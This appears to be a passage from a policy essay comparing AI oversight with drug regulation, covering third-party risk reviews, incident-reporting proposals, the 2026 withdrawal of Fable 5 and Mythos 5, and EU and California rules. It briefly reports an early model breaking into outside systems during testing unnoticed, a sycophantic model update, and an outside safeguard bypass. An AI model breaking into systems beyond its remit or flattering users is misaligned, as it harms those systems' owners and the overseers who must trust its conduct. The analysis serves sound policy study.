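The review was also far less thorough than an FDA review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The FDA, by contrast, can inspect a company's files and refuse approval. METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the company's February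 report did not adequately support its conclusion.

In March, METR (2026) was more confident in Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. By then, an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test, and nobody had found out. A lack of known incidents therefore proves little when nobody has searched the records, although the break-in does not contradict what METR said about public use. By June, METR (2026) considered periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than a single assessment when a model is released.

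### Reports from users and records of use

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to apply pharmacovigilance to AI, mainly in health care. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues examined 11 American systems for medicines, aviation, cars and computer security, and then designed a reporting system for AI in general (*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, 2025).

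Gailmard and colleagues propose two tiers of reporting. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. Developers, businesses and the public could report lesser problems voluntarily. The mandatory tier would start narrow because a broad duty could overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. The proposal would also legally protect companies that report promptly and honestly, and would send reports to existing agencies where possible, so the FDA would still receive reports of faults in medical devices. American developers of self-driving cars have had to submit crash data within one day, compared with 15 days for the most urgent drug reports.

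The recent cases show where the boundaries would be hard to draw. The sycophantic update would probably have fallen into the voluntary tier because it harmed no identifiable person on a particular day. The break-ins were clearly severe, but they happened during testing, and Gailmard and colleagues designed their system for products already in use. Even a duty that covered testing would not have helped before July, because the company had not yet found the break-ins.

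Gailmard and colleagues recognise that AI reports, like drug reports, need usage figures to show how large a risk is. Developers have those figures for models they run on their own servers. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

A developer can also search old records for a problem it has only just begun to suspect, as Anthropic did in July, when it found three incidents in a day. Rare events are still hard to find. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a serious harm, and a program detects 90% of these but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a billion conversations, it would flag 900 real cases and about a million false ones. Someone would then have to sort them using a slower, more accurate method.

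Conversation records don't show what happened to users afterward. OpenAI's estimate shows how many people talked to ChatGPT about suicide, but not how many of them it helped or harmed. Drug injury reports, in contrast, don't show how many people took the drug. Linking conversations to medical records could provide both outcomes and the number of users, but it would raise serious privacy problems. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) adds that private companies hold most of the information about how AI performs after release. For open-weight models that people run on their own computers, there may be no central record.

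### What a clean record says about catastrophe

Counting a model's uses helps estimate the risk of harms that can occur in any conversation. It helps much less with a catastrophe that needs an unusual combination of circumstances, such as a skilled attacker with a laboratory, because even a billion harmless conversations with students and programmers don't test what that attacker could do.

Counting years instead gives very little evidence about the risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe were the same every year. Three years without one would put the 95% upper confidence bound on that annual chance at 63%, and it would take about 300 years without one to lower the bound to 1%. The real risk may be far below these bounds, but support for that has to come from other evidence, such as evidence about what the models can do.

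Near misses are more common than disasters, and Anthropic describes the 2026 incidents as valuable warning shots. Aviation agencies also collect reports of near misses, which they can compare with a long record of crashes. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so nobody knows how many break-ins during tests correspond to one disaster.

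## Government review and withdrawal of frontier models in 2026

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order under which companies would release risky new AI models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The immediate concern was Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Anthropic had shared Mythos with only a small group of companies in April because it considered the model too dangerous for general release.

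The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the signing, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. The Next Web describes this review as mandatory, while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it as voluntary. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days and made participation voluntary.

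### What the June order provides

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with one danger, the use of AI to break into computers. It applies to "covered frontier models", whose hacking ability passes a threshold set through a classified benchmarking process. The order gives no figure for the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered after consulting other officials.

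A participating developer first asks the government whether its new model is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

The order does not let reviewers refuse a release, so a developer could release its model on day 31 whatever the government had found. The FDA also has 30 days to respond when a company wants to start testing a drug in people, but it can put the trial on hold. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance. However, it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

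The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The FDA also sets and applies its own standards, but it publishes them and often questions companies in front of outside advisers. The federation proposes that independent research centres with security clearance check the government's assessments, and that the government publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

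### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

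Accounts differ on whether the government had cleared the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that officials knew the launch date and did not object. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* relays the stronger claim that the company had received approval. Since the order created no power to approve a model, the two accounts may describe the same conversations.

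The withdrawal followed within days (times are Eastern):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials that its researchers have found a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from using them |
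| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has disabled both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The warning reached the top of the government partly by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a scheduled call with the White House about something else. Officials suggested he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon had also told Anthropic. At least five other companies contacted officials. The June order called for a clearinghouse to coordinate work on software flaws, but agencies had until July to set it up.

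The directive applied only to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it shut out everyone.

Access returned in stages. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter of 26 June that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5. It was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

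### Two accounts of the danger

Officials said they acted because Anthropic would not take the problem seriously. One official blamed the company's "recklessness," according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Sacks also compared what the bypass made possible to a working cyber weapon.

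Anthropic says that the first call included no details of the threat and that the company never refused to fix anything. It says the bypass was narrow and exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could have switched to a model beyond the reach of US export controls.

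Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's account of how much this bypass added to an attacker's abilities. But nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which also chose to show Moussouris the report. The government released no technical findings with its order, so outsiders could not check its claims.

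Anthropic's fix was a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

The broader disagreement was over how secure a model must be to stay on the market. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many security experts consider impossible today. Suppose 20 outside teams test a new model, and each has a 5% chance per week of finding some narrow bypass. The chance that at least one succeeds within four weeks is 1 − 0.95^80, or about 98%. If officials withdrew a model over any bypass, nearly every model would be off the market within a month, whether or not it was dangerous.

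Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a bypass on four criteria:

- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it

Drug companies similarly sort adverse events by whether they are serious and whether the label already lists them. Regulations set those criteria, but the companies drafting the severity scale would benefit from a lenient one.

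### A recall under export law

The Commerce Department has no general power to recall AI models, so it used export controls. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department can, without public consultation, send a company an "is informed" letter that immediately requires it to get a licence before exporting a particular item. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

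It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never the model's parameters. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that merely potential access to a technology has not counted as releasing it. The department could answer that people can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter itself applied to foreign nationals from every country. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive on these grounds.

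The secrecy also made the government's motives hard to judge. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials were unhappy about which organisations Anthropic had given access to Mythos, and the NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied any connection with the Defense Department dispute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argued that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publicly identifying the threat and the steps needed to remove it.

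### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, more cautiously, offering it on 26 June to a small group of customers at the government's request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback. There were no published criteria, and customers the government turned down could not appeal. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want this process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

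CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the government had given OpenAI permission to proceed, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted". The general release followed on 9 July.

The staged release delayed general access by 13 days, about 7% of the life of a model replaced after six months. A full 30-day review would take up about 16%. By comparison, a ten-month FDA review is about 4% of the life of a drug sold for 20 years. An AI developer could avoid much of this delay by letting the government test a model while the developer finishes its own checks.

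The law did not require OpenAI to cooperate, but the company had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

The White House continued to reject the comparison with drug approval. "There will not be an FDA for AI," its departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times on 3 July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Krishnan objected to a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out".

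The review framework required by the June order was ready by its deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose its contents (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, discussed it at the White House on 4 August. Those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it. Smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of the previews (Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026)), and those that have not seen the rules cannot prepare for them.

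The government has good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, since a developer that has seen a test could train a model to pass it, and detailed questions about hacking could help attackers. But it could still publish the procedure, the time limits, the kinds of evidence it wants and the consequences of a bad result.

The framework's coverage is a more serious weakness. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites sources who say the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released, so the government has left out the models for which a check before release matters most. If the government excluded them because they tend to be less capable, it would have made more sense to set a capability threshold for open models than to exempt them all.

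On 29 September Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed further voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Because the commitments are morally rather than legally binding, a company that breaks them keeps the right to sell its models, whereas a drug company that misses the conditions of an accelerated approval can lose that approval.

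The government's own testers may be open to political pressure. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had asked officials at CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, to report informally to one of its offices. This raised concerns about the centre's independence. Politics can affect drug reviews too, but the FDA reviewers who were overruled on eteplirsen and Elevidys had written down their objections, which the public could later read. Informal reporting is less likely to leave such a record.

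### How the steps compare with drug regulation

The government's actions in 2026 resembled drug approval and withdrawal in their effects, but lacked most of the procedure:

| | Medicines | Frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Laws and public guidance | A classified threshold and an unpublished framework |
| Reasons | Written explanation of a proposed withdrawal | A letter that did not specify the security concern |
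| Appeal | Hearing or written appeal to the FDA | Private talks, or a lawsuit |
| Steps short of withdrawal | New warnings, limits on who may use the drug | Limited access, but only after a complete shutdown |
| Follow-up studies | The FDA can order them | Voluntary promises from the company |

The procedure for withdrawing the drug Makena took four years, whereas Fable 5 was offline within five hours of the Commerce Department's letter. In an emergency, the health secretary can suspend a drug's approval quickly and still treat the company fairly, because the company then gets an expedited hearing. A similar rule for AI would have let officials stop Fable 5 the same evening and required them to defend the decision soon afterwards.

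The Commerce Department could also have started with a narrower restriction. Its letter of 26 June limited Mythos 5 to a list of approved institutions, much as the FDA limits thalidomide to patients in a special programme. If its first letter had done the same, companies using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software would not have lost access to it for two weeks.

Nobody required a study of what had happened while Fable 5 was available. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards. On 12 June it said that it had received no reports of a bypass that led to harm. A lack of reports is weaker evidence than a search of the records, as the break-ins Anthropic discovered later that summer showed.

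After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models, share information about serious bypasses quickly and provide computing power for government tests. These promises resemble the studies and reports that drug companies must provide after approval, but no law requires Anthropic to keep them. Anthropic wants binding rules and has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

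### Duties without an approval gate

The European Union and California have passed laws that require AI developers to assess and report risks but not to get permission before releasing a model.

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the strictest duties. The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, including open-weight models. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is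 higher. Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the company a chance to respond. The company can challenge the fine in court.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, which a rule limited to sales would not cover. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, but the law does not allow the state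 to order a company to withdraw a model.

Under the California law, loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-ins during Anthropic's tests would probably not have qualified on that ground. A bypass like the one Amazon reported would probably not qualify either, unless it led to a catastrophe. The state is due to publish summaries of incident reports from January 2027, so there is still little public evidence on how well the reporting requirement works.

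A government has less need for premarket approval if it can stop a model quickly once a problem appears. The EU can stop closed models, although its procedure is likely to take longer than a 90-minute ultimatum. For open-weight models, both laws depend on developers' own tests to catch the danger in time.

### What one recall can show

The Fable 5 episode shows that the US government can get a closed model withdrawn worldwide within hours, and that outside researchers can find in two days what thousands of hours of earlier testing missed. It does not show that a veto before release would have worked better. Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and officials reportedly raised no objection, so they might well have approved the model even if they had had the power to refuse.

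Nobody can tell whether the withdrawal prevented an attack. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and no known attack used the bypass. Nobody has measured what users lost while Fable 5 was unavailable, or how many software flaws went unrepaired while companies lacked Mythos 5.

GPT-5.6 had a staged release and no emergency withdrawal. The staging could explain the smoother release, but so could OpenAI's better relationship with the administration, its different safeguards, or the two weeks it had to learn from its competitor's experience.
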